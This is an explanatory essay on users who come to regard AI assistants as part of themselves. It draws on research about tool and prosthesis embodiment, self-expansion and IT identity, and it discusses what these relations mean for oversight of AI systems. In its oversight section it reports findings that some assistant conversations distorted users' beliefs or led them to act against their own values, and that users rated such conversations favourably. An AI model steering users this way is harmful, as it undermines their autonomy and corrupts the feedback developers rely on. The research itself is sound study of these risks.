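# When users treat AI assistants as part of themselves, and what that does to oversight

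## What does it mean for a tool to become part of a person?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a product that lets people use a language model, a computer system that has learned from large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. Some people who use one every day describe it as an extension of their own mind, much as a skilled worker may speak of a tool or an amputee of an artificial limb. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have studied tools and artificial limbs for decades, and their findings offer a basis for predicting how these users might behave. Such predictions are useful because language models make mistakes, and the companies that run them often change or withdraw them. People who regard an assistant as part of themselves may differ from those who regard it as software in whether they notice its mistakes and how they cope with the changes.

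Suppose a grant writer has used Claude every working day for a year, for outlines, first drafts and second opinions, and tells a colleague that it is now part of her. She could mean at least four things. She could mean that she can do more with Claude than she could alone. She could mean that Claude belongs to her identity, so that a description of who she is and how she thinks would be incomplete without it. She could mean that she is fond of it, or even loves it as a friend. Or she could mean that she gets nothing done on days when Claude is down. People use much the same words for all of these, and they often mean several at once.

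Researchers who work with amputees have had to sort similar remarks. Graczyk, Gill and colleagues (2019), in *The benefits of sensation on the experience of a hand*, interviewed two men who had each lost a right hand and had taken home a prosthetic one that produced feelings of touch through electrodes on the nerves of the arm. The researchers used the label "embodiment" for comments about whether the hand was the man's own or whether he felt whole. Confidence in using the hand, the attention it took and the usefulness of the sensations each had a separate label.

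### The body

"Embodiment" has no settled meaning even among specialists. Zbinden, Lendaro and Ortiz-Catalan (2022), in *Prosthetic embodiment*, reviewed some 120 articles on artificial limbs that use the word. Thirty-four gave no definition, and the other 86 contained 125 definitions. About 40 per cent of the definitions concern processing, meaning that the brain comes to handle the artificial limb with the resources it normally uses for a real one. About 56 per cent concern experience, the feeling that the limb is part of one's body, and a few combine the two. Either could occur without the other, since a brain might plan movements around a limb that its wearer still regards as equipment. A definition of embodiment therefore has to include both cases, so that an object counts as embodied if the brain processes it, or the person experiences it, as if it were part of the body. When interpreting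 a particular finding, it helps to know which of the two the researchers measured.

The main concept on the processing side is the body schema, the brain's working model of the body's position and reach. It guides movement without conscious thought and changes quickly as a person acts. A person relies on it when she walks through a narrow doorway without comparing its width with her shoulders. Researchers usually distinguish it from the body image, which is what a person perceives, believes and feels about her body, although Zbinden and colleagues note that how the two are related is still disputed. Handheld tools can also alter the brain's representations of the body, which makes it harder to say what is special about an artificial limb.

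Zbinden and colleagues favour splitting the experience into two feelings that researchers can measure separately. The sense of ownership is the feeling that a body part or an object is mine. The sense of agency is the feeling that I am producing an action. When a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient feels that the arm is hers but not that she is moving it. The opposite happens in a video game, where the player feels that she is making a character jump but not that its legs are hers.

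In a common explanation of the sense of agency, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to an internal model, which predicts what the movement should look and feel like. If the sensations that follow match the prediction, the person feels that she made the movement. One model of the sense of ownership involves three different comparisons, made in order: whether the object looks like the body part, whether its posture fits the body's current posture, and whether the remaining sensations agree. The sense of ownership arises only if all three match.

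A sense of ownership also distinguishes incorporation from bodily extension. Extension increases what the body can do, as a rake extends a gardener's reach, but she can put the rake away without feeling that she has lost a part of herself. Incorporation makes the object count as a body part and changes the person's sense of ownership. Some researchers reserve the term for objects that replace a missing body part, such as an artificial leg. They think the brain already has a model of what a human body contains, and can incorporate an object only where that model has a place for it. *Hands only illusion*, by Tsakiris, Carpenter and colleagues, supports this view. In its experiments, touching a person's hand and a visible object at the same time produced a sense of ownership for body parts but not for other objects. If this view is right, a device that adds something no human body ever had can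 only be an extension, however long its owner uses it.

### The self beyond the body

The grant writer was probably talking about her self, though, rather than her body, and the self has less definite boundaries. Technology researchers have drawn on three accounts, each from a different field, of how the self comes to include outside things.

The first answer comes from consumer research. Synthesizing earlier work, Belk (1988) argued in *Possessions and the Extended Self* that people's possessions both contribute to their identities and reflect them. He meant this to cover how people live with their possessions as well as what they choose to buy. On this view, a car or a record collection can be part of who someone is, whether or not their brain treats it in any special way. An AI assistant fits this view a little awkwardly because its user owns only an account.

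Psychologists who study close relationships have a similar idea, called self-expansion. They propose that people want to become more capable, and that in a close relationship they come to treat the other person's resources, perspectives and characteristics as partly their own. In 1992 Aron, Aron and Smollan published the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale, which is based on this idea. A respondent thinks of a particular person and looks at seven pairs of circles, in which one circle represents herself and the other represents that person. The pairs range from separate circles to circles that almost coincide, and she picks the pair that best describes the relationship.

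The task takes less than a minute. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015), in *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, tried it on 772 people in the United States and found that the answers agreed well with much longer questionnaires, with a correlation of 0.85 between the circles and an index of closeness built from several measures. They also point out that the scale is neutral about why someone feels close. That is convenient for studying closeness to a husband or a sister, but it is a problem with an AI assistant, because the grant writer could choose heavily overlapping circles for any of her four meanings.

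A recent survey illustrates the difficulty. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed answers from 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used text-based AI for social purposes, three quarters of them through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. They sorted them into five groups. The group that reported the most overlap with the AI averaged 5.69 out of 7 on the overlapping-circles scale. Its members also gave the highest ratings to both companionship and usefulness as motives, and about two thirds of them cast the AI as a friend, partner, spouse or sibling. At the other end, a group of about 8 per cent chose circles that did not touch, but still rated usefulness as a motive at 4.56 out of 7.

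Sahandi and Banks interpret the joint rise in usefulness and closeness as self-expansion, but enthusiasts who rate everything highly would produce much the same pattern. The ratings of whether the AI can feel fit that explanation less well, since even the closest group averaged 3.94, just under the midpoint. High overlap therefore does not seem to require a belief that the AI can feel, but the circles alone cannot show whether a user has come to see the assistant as part of herself or has grown fond of it. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human–computer interaction, proposes a version of the circles, running from "separated" to "merged", to classify relations between AI and the self. The proposal is based on a reading of the literature and is not yet supported by data from users.

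The third account is the only one designed for technology. *Me, My Self, and I(T)* (Carter and Grover, 2015) defines information technology (IT) identity as the extent to which a person views using a technology as "integral to his or her sense of self". The idea grew partly out of a 2010 study in which Carter, Grover and a colleague asked students to go without their mobile phones for 24 hours and describe their reactions. In the University of Washington's *Information School's Michelle Carter explores our 'IT identities'* (2015), Carter explained that as people get used to a phone, they begin to count what it makes possible, such as being easy to reach, among their personal capabilities. She had been surprised that the students treated the phone as part of their identities, and were not simply "addicted" to it or "overly dependent" on it.

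IT identity has three parts: relatedness, a person's feeling of connection with the technology; emotional energy, her enthusiasm when she thinks of herself in relation to it; and dependence, her reliance on it. In *Beyond the prompt*, Godinho, Oliveira and Neves (2026) measured all three by asking 312 ChatGPT users to rate statements such as "I am connected with ChatGPT", "I feel energized" and "I am reliant on ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. The averages were between 3.5 and 3.7, slightly below the midpoint. Correlations between the parts ranged from 0.66 to 0.81, and Godinho and colleagues treat the parts as reflections of a single identity.

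They are less interchangeable than that suggests. The correlation between dependence and emotional energy is 0.66, so each accounts for less than half of the variation in the other, and many people could rely heavily on ChatGPT without being enthusiastic about it. None of the nine statements mentions identity either, which is odd for a measure of identity. A person can agree with another of the statements, that she is "linked with" ChatGPT, and still regard it as entirely separate from herself.

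### Self-extension, attachment, dependence and deference

The circles can reflect love, and IT identity includes dependence by definition, so we can't predict from a high score on either what a user will do when her assistant changes. Four relations need separate names, and each can occur without the others.

Self-extension means counting something outside the body as part of who one is or how one thinks. It concerns how a person sees herself, which is separate from the philosophical argument that a notebook can literally be part of its owner's mind. A novelist may regard her notebooks as part of how she thinks even though she doesn't feel affection for them as she would for a companion, can manage a day without them, and crosses out half of what is in them.

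Attachment is an emotional bond with the assistant as someone other than oneself. A man who loves his brother knows that his brother is another person, and he may manage a week without speaking to him and think him wrong about nearly everything.

A user depends on an assistant if she has difficulty functioning without it, however she feels about it. An accountant may detest the program that holds all her firm's records, but she cannot work when it fails. Dependence is not always harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation. In their view, she has lost a skill but has no less power over her own life.

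Deference means accepting an answer because one thinks its source knows better. A patient who takes tablets prescribed by a doctor she has met only once is deferring, even though she has no bond with the doctor and doesn't think of the doctor as part of herself. Sharma and colleagues say that treating doctors as authorities is common and appropriate, but note that a doctor's control over both the treatment and the patient's understanding of it creates a risk.

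Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, came close to this division in a study of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer site. Language models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones from "none" to "severe" on separate scales for attachment, for reliance and dependency, and for "authority projection", a strong form of deference. The rating guide illustrates the levels with sample phrases that are not quotations from users, such as "You know better than me" for moderate authority projection and "I can't get through my day without you" for severe dependency. Self-extension has no scale of its own. It appears at the top of the attachment scale, where "severe" means an identity enmeshed with the AI, as in "I don't know who I am without you". A user who considers Claude part of how she thinks, but has little emotional attachment to it, doesn't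 clearly fit on that scale.

The distinctions matter because the four relations give a user different reasons to act. Someone who only depends on Claude should accept any replacement that does the work as well, and has little reason to mind if a journalist criticises Claude. Someone attached to Claude might well mind both the replacement and the criticism. A deferential user may leave an answer unchecked because she trusts Claude more than herself, while a user who counts Claude as part of how she thinks may do so because the answer feels like her own idea.

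### Products, models and the ways they change

When the grant writer says "Claude", she means a product. The model is the trained system that produces the product's answers, and the developer can replace the model while the product keeps its name and its place on her screen. A product may also offer several models at once. About 60 per cent of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues drew from one week in December 2025 ran on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rest ran on others.

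Survey researchers have mostly asked about the product rather than a particular model. Godinho and colleagues, for example, asked people whether they felt connected with "ChatGPT". Sahandi and Banks analysed answers from people who had created their AI companion about 19 months earlier on average, and a product such as ChatGPT has usually gone through several models in that time. These people could feel close to a name, a store of past conversations, a way of working, or the manner of one particular model. Their answers don't show which, and this matters a great deal once the model changes.

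An update changes how an assistant behaves while the product stays available. The developer may retrain the model, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, or make a newer model the default. Users expect some of these changes. Those surveyed by Godinho and colleagues agreed fairly strongly (5.27 out of 7) that ChatGPT's features change over time. A withdrawal removes a particular model from use. Developers usually give notice first (deprecation) and remove the model later (retirement). A product can go through both kinds of change under the same name. For example, a developer may make a new model the default but keep the old one in a menu, which is an update, and then remove the old one from the menu, which is a withdrawal.

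Artificial limbs offer a rough parallel to AI assistants. The two men in the study by Graczyk and colleagues wore the same prosthetic hand through three stages, and the researchers switched on its sensation only in the second. The men kept the same hand while its function changed, as happens when an AI assistant is updated. Explantation, the surgical removal of an implanted device, is closer to withdrawing the assistant.

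### Two levels of oversight

Oversight is the ability to notice and correct an AI system's faults. Users are responsible for overseeing individual answers. If the grant writer looks up a statistic in Claude's draft, finds that it is wrong and removes it, that corrects one application, but the next person to ask may get the same wrong figure. Preventing that requires correcting the system, which is the responsibility of developers and the public. Developers can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model. The public, through researchers, journalists, courts and regulators, can expose a fault and press for a remedy.

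Developers learn about faults partly from users and have long used people's ratings of answers in training, so weak checking by users can affect the system as a whole. Sharma and colleagues examined Claude.ai conversations on which users had left feedback. They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions than to the average conversation. People may fail to notice the problem or, as Sharma and colleagues allow, many may really want to defer, and a developer can't tell which from the ratings alone.

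Some users notice only after they have acted. About 0.018 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations showed signs that a user had already acted against their own values, on the assistant's advice or using its words. Some of these users had sent a personal message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me".

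## Does the brain treat a tool or a prosthesis as part of the body?

In 1911 the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes told the Royal College of Physicians that a woman's model of her own body could stretch to include the feather on her hat. This would let her duck just low enough to keep the feather from hitting a low beam, without thinking about it. Makin and Krakauer (2023) retell the example in *Against cortical reorganisation* and argue against it. They accept that the feeling is vivid. A driver may feel that the space around her body has expanded to include the car, and a writer may seem to sense the paper through the tip of a pencil. But they doubt that the brain's representation of the body changes to match.

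### The case for embodiment

The best-known evidence comes from monkeys. Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura, in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), taught macaques to pull in food with a rake, then recorded from neurons in a region of the parietal lobe that receives both touch and visual signals. Some neurons there fire both when something touches the hand and when the monkey sees something near the hand. Such a neuron's visual receptive field is the area in which a visible object makes it fire.

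The researchers mapped these fields by moving food towards and away from the monkey's hand and noting where a neuron began to respond. Before the monkey used the rake, the fields lay close around the hand. After it had raked in food for a few minutes, some of them ran the whole length of the rake or covered all the space that the monkey could now reach. Merely holding the rake did not have this effect, and the fields shrank back within minutes after the monkey stopped using it. The researchers took this to mean that the rake had become part of the monkey's body schema. Maravita and Iriki (2004), in *Tools for the body (schema)*, later compared the change to a hand growing to the tip of the tool.

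Experiments on people have produced similar results. Many of them concern peripersonal space, the zone just around the body in which the brain combines touch with sight and sound. Some patients with damage to the right side of the brain can feel a touch on the left hand, but don't notice it if they see something near the right hand at the same moment. An object farther from the right hand interferes less. *Tool-use* (Martel, Cardinali and colleagues, 2016) reviews several studies in which using a tool briefly made distant objects interfere more, as if they were near the hand.

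Canes have a similar effect. When blindfolded sighted people explored their surroundings with a cane for a few minutes, the zone around the hand stretched, but it had shrunk back by the next day. In blind people who used a cane every day, the zone extended towards the tip whenever they held the cane, but not when they held a handle of the same weight.

All of this concerns the space around the body, whereas the forearm bisection task was designed to measure how people perceive the body itself. *How Tool-Use Shapes Body Metric Representation* describes the procedure. A blindfolded person rests her right forearm inside a clear plastic box. With her left index finger, she points to the spot on top of the box that she thinks is halfway between her right elbow and the tip of her middle finger. The box prevents her from touching the arm and correcting herself. Her score is the distance from her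 elbow to that spot, as a percentage of the distance from elbow to fingertip. If the full distance is 44 cm and she points 22 cm from the elbow, she scores 50. If she points to 24 cm after using a tool, her score rises to about 55. Her elbow has not moved, so the farther midpoint suggests that she perceives her arm as longer after using the tool.

Sposito, Bolognini and colleagues found such a shift in 2012 after people trained with a 60 cm tool, but not after training with a 20 cm one. The researchers concluded, according to the systematic review *Body Schema plasticity of the arm*, that the representation of the arm changes when a tool extends the natural range of action. Tool length also affected judgements of reach in an experiment that Martel and colleagues describe. People thought they could reach farther after using a tool that added 60 cm to the arm, but not after using a short one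 that added nothing.

Using a tool also changes how people move. *The Embodiment of Objects*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment with a 40 cm mechanical grabber. After putting it down, people reached for things with their bare hand as someone with a longer arm would. Blindfolded participants who were touched on the elbow and fingertip also pointed to places farther apart than they had before using the grabber.

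In the rubber hand illusion, which requires no tool or practice, a person sits with one hand hidden behind a screen and looks at a rubber hand that lies in line with her body. An experimenter strokes both hands at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. *Reachability and the sense of embodiment in amputees using prostheses* (Gouzien, de Vignemont and colleagues, 2017) summarises two ways to measure this. One is a questionnaire in which the person rates statements such as that the rubber hand seemed to be her own. The other is proprioceptive drift, the shift towards the rubber hand in where she says her hidden hand is. For comparison, the experimenter repeats the procedure with the strokes out of time.

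The questionnaire records an experience, while drift is indirect evidence of where the brain estimates the hand to be. Both depend on fairly strict conditions. *A multi-dimensional framework for prosthetic embodiment* (Zbinden, Lendaro and Ortiz-Catalan, 2022) lists them. A mismatch of 300 to 400 milliseconds between the seen and felt strokes weakens the illusion considerably, and so does a gap of more than 20 to 30 cm between the two hands. Colour and material matter little, since people have felt ownership of wooden and metal hands, but shape matters a great deal, as Tsakiris and colleagues found when they tried objects that did not look like body parts. Researchers have since extended the method to whole virtual bodies, some of which speak.

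### Brain scans of people who use prostheses and tools

These experiments measured the space around a hand, the length of an arm or the position of a hidden hand, and only inferred how the brain represents the tool itself. Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist now at Cambridge, and her colleagues looked more directly, at areas of the occipitotemporal cortex, towards the back and side of the brain, that respond more strongly to pictures of hands than to pictures of other things. If a person's brain has come to treat her artificial hand as a hand, these areas are a reasonable place to look for the change.

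*Artificial limb representation in amputees* (van den Heiligenberg, Orlov and colleagues, 2018) studied 32 people who were missing a hand. Half had lost it and half were born without it. Participants reported how many hours they wore a prosthesis and how often they used it in 27 everyday activities, such as taking money out of a wallet. They then looked at pictures in a brain scanner. The more someone used a prosthesis in daily life, the more strongly the visual areas that respond to hands also responded to pictures of prostheses, even hooks, which can grip like a hand but don't look like one. People who used a prosthesis more also showed closer coordination at rest between these visual areas and the areas that control and feel the hand.

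The team also scanned 24 people with two hands, including some who often saw a friend or relative use a prosthesis. The link between exposure and brain response was much weaker in this group, so familiarity with seeing prostheses is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers saw their result as a possible neural basis for embodiment.

However, the brain areas that respond to hands overlap with those that respond to handheld tools, so a stronger response to a prosthesis could mean that the brain was treating it as a hand, a tool, or something else. Maimon-Mor and Makin (2020), in *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?*, went back to the same 32 people and 24 controls to find out which. They compared patterns of activity across several hundred small volumes of brain tissue, rather than the total activity in an area. In this method, two kinds of object count as similar if they produce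 similar patterns.

The pictures showed hands, tools, cosmetic prostheses made to look like hands, and active prostheses that can grip. In people with two hands, the patterns of brain activity followed appearance, so cosmetic prostheses produced patterns similar to those for hands, and active ones produced patterns similar to those for tools. If prosthesis users embody artificial limbs, both kinds should produce more hand-like patterns in them than in people with two hands. Maimon-Mor and Makin found no such difference (p = 0.64), and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by about five to one. People who used their prostheses more did not show more hand-like patterns either (a correlation of −0.03). The patterns for prostheses were also no more tool-like in prosthesis users than in people with two hands.

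In the users' brains, the representations of a lifelike cosmetic hand and a metal hook had become more similar, forming a category separate from both hands and tools. The grouping was stronger in people who used a prosthesis more, but the correlation was 0.43, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation between people unexplained. Twenty-six of the users also saw pictures of their own prosthesis, and their brains represented it as *less* like a hand than the controls' brains represented a similar-looking limb.

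The same thing seems to happen with an ordinary tool. *Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2021) compared seven experienced London litter pickers with 12 novices. All of them watched first-person videos of a hand, a litter-picking tool or a pair of tongs picking things up. The experts' brains separated the litter-picking tool from the hand more sharply than the novices' did. Compared individually with the novices, five of the seven experts showed this difference.

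The expert group had only seven people, and their experience varied widely. One used a litter picker for two and a half hours every day, and another for an hour a week. Participants in both studies were also only watching, so the scans may not show how their brains plan movements. Schone and colleagues found no sign that experts represented the tool as more hand-like in a region of the left parietal cortex involved in planning the use of hands and tools, but that analysis was exploratory and also used responses to videos.

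### Makin and Krakauer's case against the rake experiment

Makin took part in all three imaging studies. She and John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, have argued that the rake experiment never justified the conclusion people drew from it. They spend most of their article arguing that areas of the cortex do not take on new functions after blindness, amputation or a stroke, and they use tools as a final test of how flexible the brain's maps of the body are.

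Makin and Krakauer suggest that the monkeys' neurons may have responded to the food rather than to a longer body. A monkey that has just raked in several pellets has reason to expect another, so distant food may have begun to signal a meal. When the experimenters used bait that the monkey could not eat, the visual responses disappeared. The monkey may also have tensed its muscles in anticipation. The experimenters had immobilised its hand, but they did not record slight muscle activity. Makin and Krakauer add that neurons of this type are rare in the region, at about 6 per cent by one count. They also point out that the embodiment theory predicts the fields should grow by exactly as much as the rake adds to the arm, but the experimenters did not measure the change precisely enough to test this.

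The comparison with passive holding partly addresses this. In that condition the monkey held the same rake and saw the same food, so neither holding the rake nor seeing the food can explain the difference alone. But the comparison can't rule out expectation, because using the rake gives a monkey both a longer reach and a run of successful attempts to get food.

Another objection is that even perfect measurements of the visual fields would describe the space near the hand, which is only a stand-in for the body. The fields may also change for other reasons, such as attention or arousal. Makin and Krakauer make a related point about a study that measured electrical activity on the scalp while people held a stick, and found that the brain locates a touch on the stick in much the same way as a touch on the body. They reply that all information about the stick arrives through receptors in the hand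 holding it, so the brain may simply be processing signals from the hand.

They also have a more general reason for doubt. People lead different lives and handle different objects, but the layout of the body in the brain is much the same from person to person. If any useful object could become part of that layout, they would expect more variety. This argument is weaker than the others, because a change that fades within minutes, as the monkeys' did, could happen every day without changing the permanent layout.

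### How defenders of embodiment reply

Some researchers who favour embodiment accept part of the criticism. Martel and colleagues think that tools alter the body schema, but they interpret the rake experiment as showing a change in the monkey's map of reachable space. As evidence that the body schema changes, they rely on experiments in which people's movements or judgements of their arms changed.

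The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body* reported two objections to the grabber study from the neuroscientist Michael Arbib. He suggested that people might have moved more slowly after putting the grabber down because they were less confident, and that when they pointed to their elbow and fingertip, they might have been pointing into an altered space. Lucilla Cardinali, who ran the study, answered that the movement was easy and that participants had done it well from the start. Angelo Maravita, Iriki's co-author on the 2004 review, added that only the features of movement related to arm length had changed. Loss of confidence would probably have affected the grip as well, so Cardinali and Maravita have the stronger argument on that point. Arbib's objection about space is harder to dismiss, because people can only show where they think their elbow is by pointing to a location in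 space.

Another possible explanation is that using a tool just draws a person's attention to its tip. Martel and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers measured how much a person's skin sweated as a medical needle approached either her hand or a tool she was holding. After she had used the tool to fetch distant objects, her skin responded more to a needle far from her hand, and the change extended along the tool instead of appearing only at the tip. Training that directed her attention to the same place without tool use did not have this effect.

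Results on judged distance are less consistent. In one experiment that Martel and colleagues describe, people who reached for a target with a baton judged the target to be closer than it was, but only if they intended to use the baton. *Using a Stick Does Not Necessarily Alter Judged Distances or Reachability* (2011) reported that the effect does not always appear. Its introduction also suggests that people may judge distance in relation to how far they can reach. A stick would then change the scale they use to judge distance without changing how the brain represents the arm.

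Newer work supports distinguishing how the brain represents the arm from how it represents reach. *Practice-dependent changes in body representation but not in reaching distance* (October 2026) found that practice with a virtual tool changed how people represented their bodies but not their reaching distance. If a tool altered only the map of nearby space, a change in reaching distance without a change in body representation would be more likely. A review from the same month, *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, describes an experiment that combined tools with the rubber hand illusion. Participants held a short tool and watched a rubber hand holding a long one while an experimenter stroked the tips of both tools at the same time. They perceived their own forearm as longer afterward, but only if they had actively used the tools beforehand and felt that the rubber hand and its tool were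 theirs.

### Is "body part or tool" a false choice?

Zbinden and colleagues think researchers often oversimplify by asking whether someone perceives a prosthesis as a body part or as a tool. In their framework, embodiment is a matter of degree that depends on what the person is doing, and only a biological hand meets the demands of every activity. A rubber hand lying still doesn't have to do anything, so matching sight and touch are enough to give a person a strong illusion that it is part of her body. The illusion weakens once she needs to use the hand, because she can't control it. A diner has no reason to feel that chopsticks lying on the table are part of her, but when she uses them they move as she intends, and she may partly embody them through her sense of agency.

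The framework explains why we may learn little about daily life from laboratory results, and Zbinden and colleagues recommend testing prostheses in conditions as close to daily life as possible. It is less useful for prediction, because they deliberately leave open how much ownership and agency each contribute. The brain scans fit their complaint about the question reasonably well, because Maimon-Mor and Makin allowed for a third answer from the start and found it.

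*Rewiring the evolution of the human hand* (Marucci, Maddaluno and colleagues, 2024) complicates the rule that the brain treats only hand-shaped objects as part of the body. In four virtual reality experiments with 87 healthy people, some participants saw a large pair of tweezers at the end of the arm in place of their right hand. A device vibrated against the thumb or index finger, and the participant had to indicate which. At the same moment, a light flashed on either the matching arm of the tweezers or the other one. A misleading light slows people down, and researchers use the size of the delay as an indirect measure of embodiment. The delay was about 118 milliseconds with the tweezers and 85 with a virtual hand.

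The tweezers had this advantage only when people had practised popping coloured spheres with them. Without practice, the delays for a hand, tweezers and a wrench did not differ reliably. Practice therefore seems to matter more than shape, at least on this measure. But Marucci and colleagues note that lights at the tip of an ordinary handheld tool can produce the same kind of delay. The result shows that people linked what they saw on the tweezers with what they felt in their fingers, but not that they felt the tweezers were part of them.

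*Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation* (August 2026) treats ownership, agency and changes in the body schema as separate components of tool embodiment. A scan of visual areas, a pointing task and a questionnaire may therefore produce different results for the same prosthesis without any of them being wrong.

### What users say about their artificial limbs

People who live with artificial limbs can describe the experience, which scans can't show. *Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses* (Middleton and Ortiz-Catalan, 2020) reports interviews with three Swedish men who had each lost an arm above the elbow. Surgeons had anchored a prosthesis to the bone of each man's arm and placed electrodes in his nerves and muscles, so he could control the hand and receive some sensation from it. The men had used these arms at home for two to six years.

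All three men regarded the arm as part of the body, at least to some extent. One had thought of his earlier prosthesis, which fitted over the stump with a socket, as a tool he carried. He said of the new one, "I don't carry it; it *is* me." But when the interviewer asked whether it was part of his self, in the sense of his identity, he replied, "Maybe not that far, but along those lines." Another said his prosthesis was a tool only in the way that his biological hand was one. The third felt that his was a tool when he needed to do something quickly and it couldn't keep up. He also said he didn't feel like himself without the arm.

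Reliable control seems to have mattered more to the three users than touch. They described the sensation from the prosthetic hand as electric or numb, and two of them saw little benefit in it. They were much more enthusiastic about a hand that opened when they meant it to, and their feeling of having an arm weakened when the hand failed. One man had to send his hand away for repair for two or three weeks, which he found very hard because it had become such a part of him. He also said he disliked the prosthesis when it was broken and could get angry at it.

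The arm also changed how the men felt the hand they had lost. *Measuring embodiment*, a review of methods, explains that amputees often feel as if the missing hand has drawn back into the stump, and using a prosthesis can bring it back out to a more natural position. All three men reported that the phantom hand moved out to meet the artificial one when they put the prosthesis on, and for one of them it began to follow the artificial hand's movements almost exactly.

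The interviews covered only three men, all with an unusually advanced device. Ortiz-Catalan's group works on the technology, but Middleton, who conducted the interviews, was independent of the developers. Users of more ordinary prostheses are less emphatic. Maimon-Mor and Makin cite their earlier work, in which one-handed people, as a group, responded neutrally to statements about embodying their own prostheses.

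Feeling close to a prosthesis does not necessarily make people misjudge it. Gouzien and colleagues asked amputees which targets on a table they could reach, and analysed the answers of 11. With the prosthesis, they thought they could reach about 71 cm but could reach only 64. They overestimated the reach of their other arm almost as much, and both errors were larger than those of people with two hands. The researchers also scored how well each patient had integrated the prosthesis into their life, based on hours of wear, usefulness, appearance and how far the patient felt they had made it their own. Patients with higher scores made smaller errors with the prosthesis relative to their errors with the other arm. Hours of wear account for 40 per cent of the score, so practice could explain much of this link.

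### How many people wear them, and how many give up

If embodiment determined whether people kept an artificial limb, low rates of use would suggest that embodiment is rare. Gouzien and colleagues report that about 25 per cent of arm amputees wear a prosthesis all day, around half wear one for particular activities, and around 25 per cent eventually abandon it. Maimon-Mor and Makin cite a figure of 45 per cent for regular use. *A national study of Veterans with major upper limb amputation* (2019) found heavier use among American veterans who had lost one arm. In its figures on hours of wear, 77 per cent used a device every day and 52 per cent used one for at least eight hours, while 19 per cent used one for less than two.

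A review of 25 years of research, cited in *Perceptions of satisfaction, usability and desirability of the DEKA Arm*, found that an average of 26 per cent of adults abandoned body-powered prosthetic arms and 23 per cent abandoned those controlled by electrical signals from the muscles. Better hardware does not seem to have helped much. In *Beyond the Device*, Toda (2026) describes a recent survey that found technological progress had made no significant difference to acceptance, and argues that training and giving users a say in the choice of limb matter more.

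Hours of wear are also a poor guide to how much people use a prosthesis. The O&P EDGE, a trade publication, reported on a study of people with below-elbow amputations who wore their prostheses for an average of 12.8 hours a day. They made about 257 movements a day with the prosthesis, or roughly one every three minutes of wear, and one person made only 23.

People who give up a prosthesis mostly do so for practical reasons. The veterans complained that their devices did too little, were too much fuss, fitted badly or were heavy and tiring. Half of those who had abandoned a muscle-controlled arm said it was broken or unreliable. A lack of embodiment could explain some of these complaints, since a limb that feels foreign may also feel heavier. But according to Zbinden and colleagues, the claim that people must embody a prosthesis to accept it is unfounded. A person can wear an arm all day because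 it is useful for tasks such as holding shopping.

### What is settled and what is disputed

There is good evidence that a few minutes of purposeful work with a long tool can change how people move and how they judge the length of their arm, and that such effects can fade quickly. It is also well established that people can come to feel that a rubber hand is theirs. Researchers disagree about whether tool use changes the brain's model of the body, its map of nearby space, or attention and expectation, and the monkey recordings can't settle which.

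Researchers also disagree about how years of practice change the brain's response to a tool. On the embodiment account, the response should become more like the response to a hand, but in the visual areas that Makin's group scanned, it became less like it. Both could be true of the same litter picker if her visual system distinguishes the tool from her hand while her motor system plans movements for a longer arm. To find out, researchers would need to record from the areas that control movement while experienced users use their tools.

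## Which of these findings carry over to an AI assistant?

A rake or a prosthetic hand moves when its user moves, but an AI assistant responds in words and has no position in space, so many of the tests used in tool research, such as pointing to the middle of the forearm, have no equivalent for it. The conditions that favour embodiment are easier to apply to an assistant. People embody an object more readily if it responds at once, does what they intend and works reliably, and if they have practised with it and can use it without thinking about it.

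### The conditions for embodiment

The timing limits are strict for anything that moves like a part of the body. Zbinden and colleagues report that people notice a delay of 200 milliseconds between making a movement and seeing it, and that their sense of agency tends to weaken as the delay grows. But in one experiment, participants who could attribute a delayed movement either to themselves or to an outside cause still attributed it to themselves at delays of up to 1.1 seconds. People may also tolerate longer delays for events outside the body. A chat assistant may start answering within a second or two or work on a hard question for several minutes, and unpredictable delays also weaken the sense of agency.

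*Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) describes a virtual reality system in which the user speaks, a language model rewrites what she said, and her avatar says the new version in a copy of her voice. The designers want her to experience the altered speech as her own, and they warn that a long delay could make it seem like the work of an outside machine. Their prototype takes about 11.6 seconds, including 7.5 to generate the voice. They had not yet tested whether users feel that the words are theirs.

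A person also has looser control over an assistant than over a hand. The sense of agency depends partly on correct prediction, and the grant writer can't predict the sentences that Claude will write. She chooses the task and decides whether to keep the result, but that may not be enough to give her a sense of agency. Zbinden and colleagues describe evidence that people feel agency over the image of a hand only if the finger they meant to move is the one that moves. Getting a good paragraph on a slightly different subject from the one she asked about is a little like seeing the wrong finger move.

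Reliability mattered a great deal to the three Swedish men with prosthetic arms. An AI assistant's failures are obvious when it is unavailable, but often not when it is wrong.

Practice is the condition for embodiment that AI assistants meet best. Someone who has used one every working day for a year has practised far longer than the people who embodied virtual tweezers after using them to pop coloured spheres. But practice also teaches users what a tool is bad at, and the brains of experienced litter pickers distinguished the tool from the hand more sharply than novices' brains did. So a person can become very skilled with an assistant without regarding it as part of herself.

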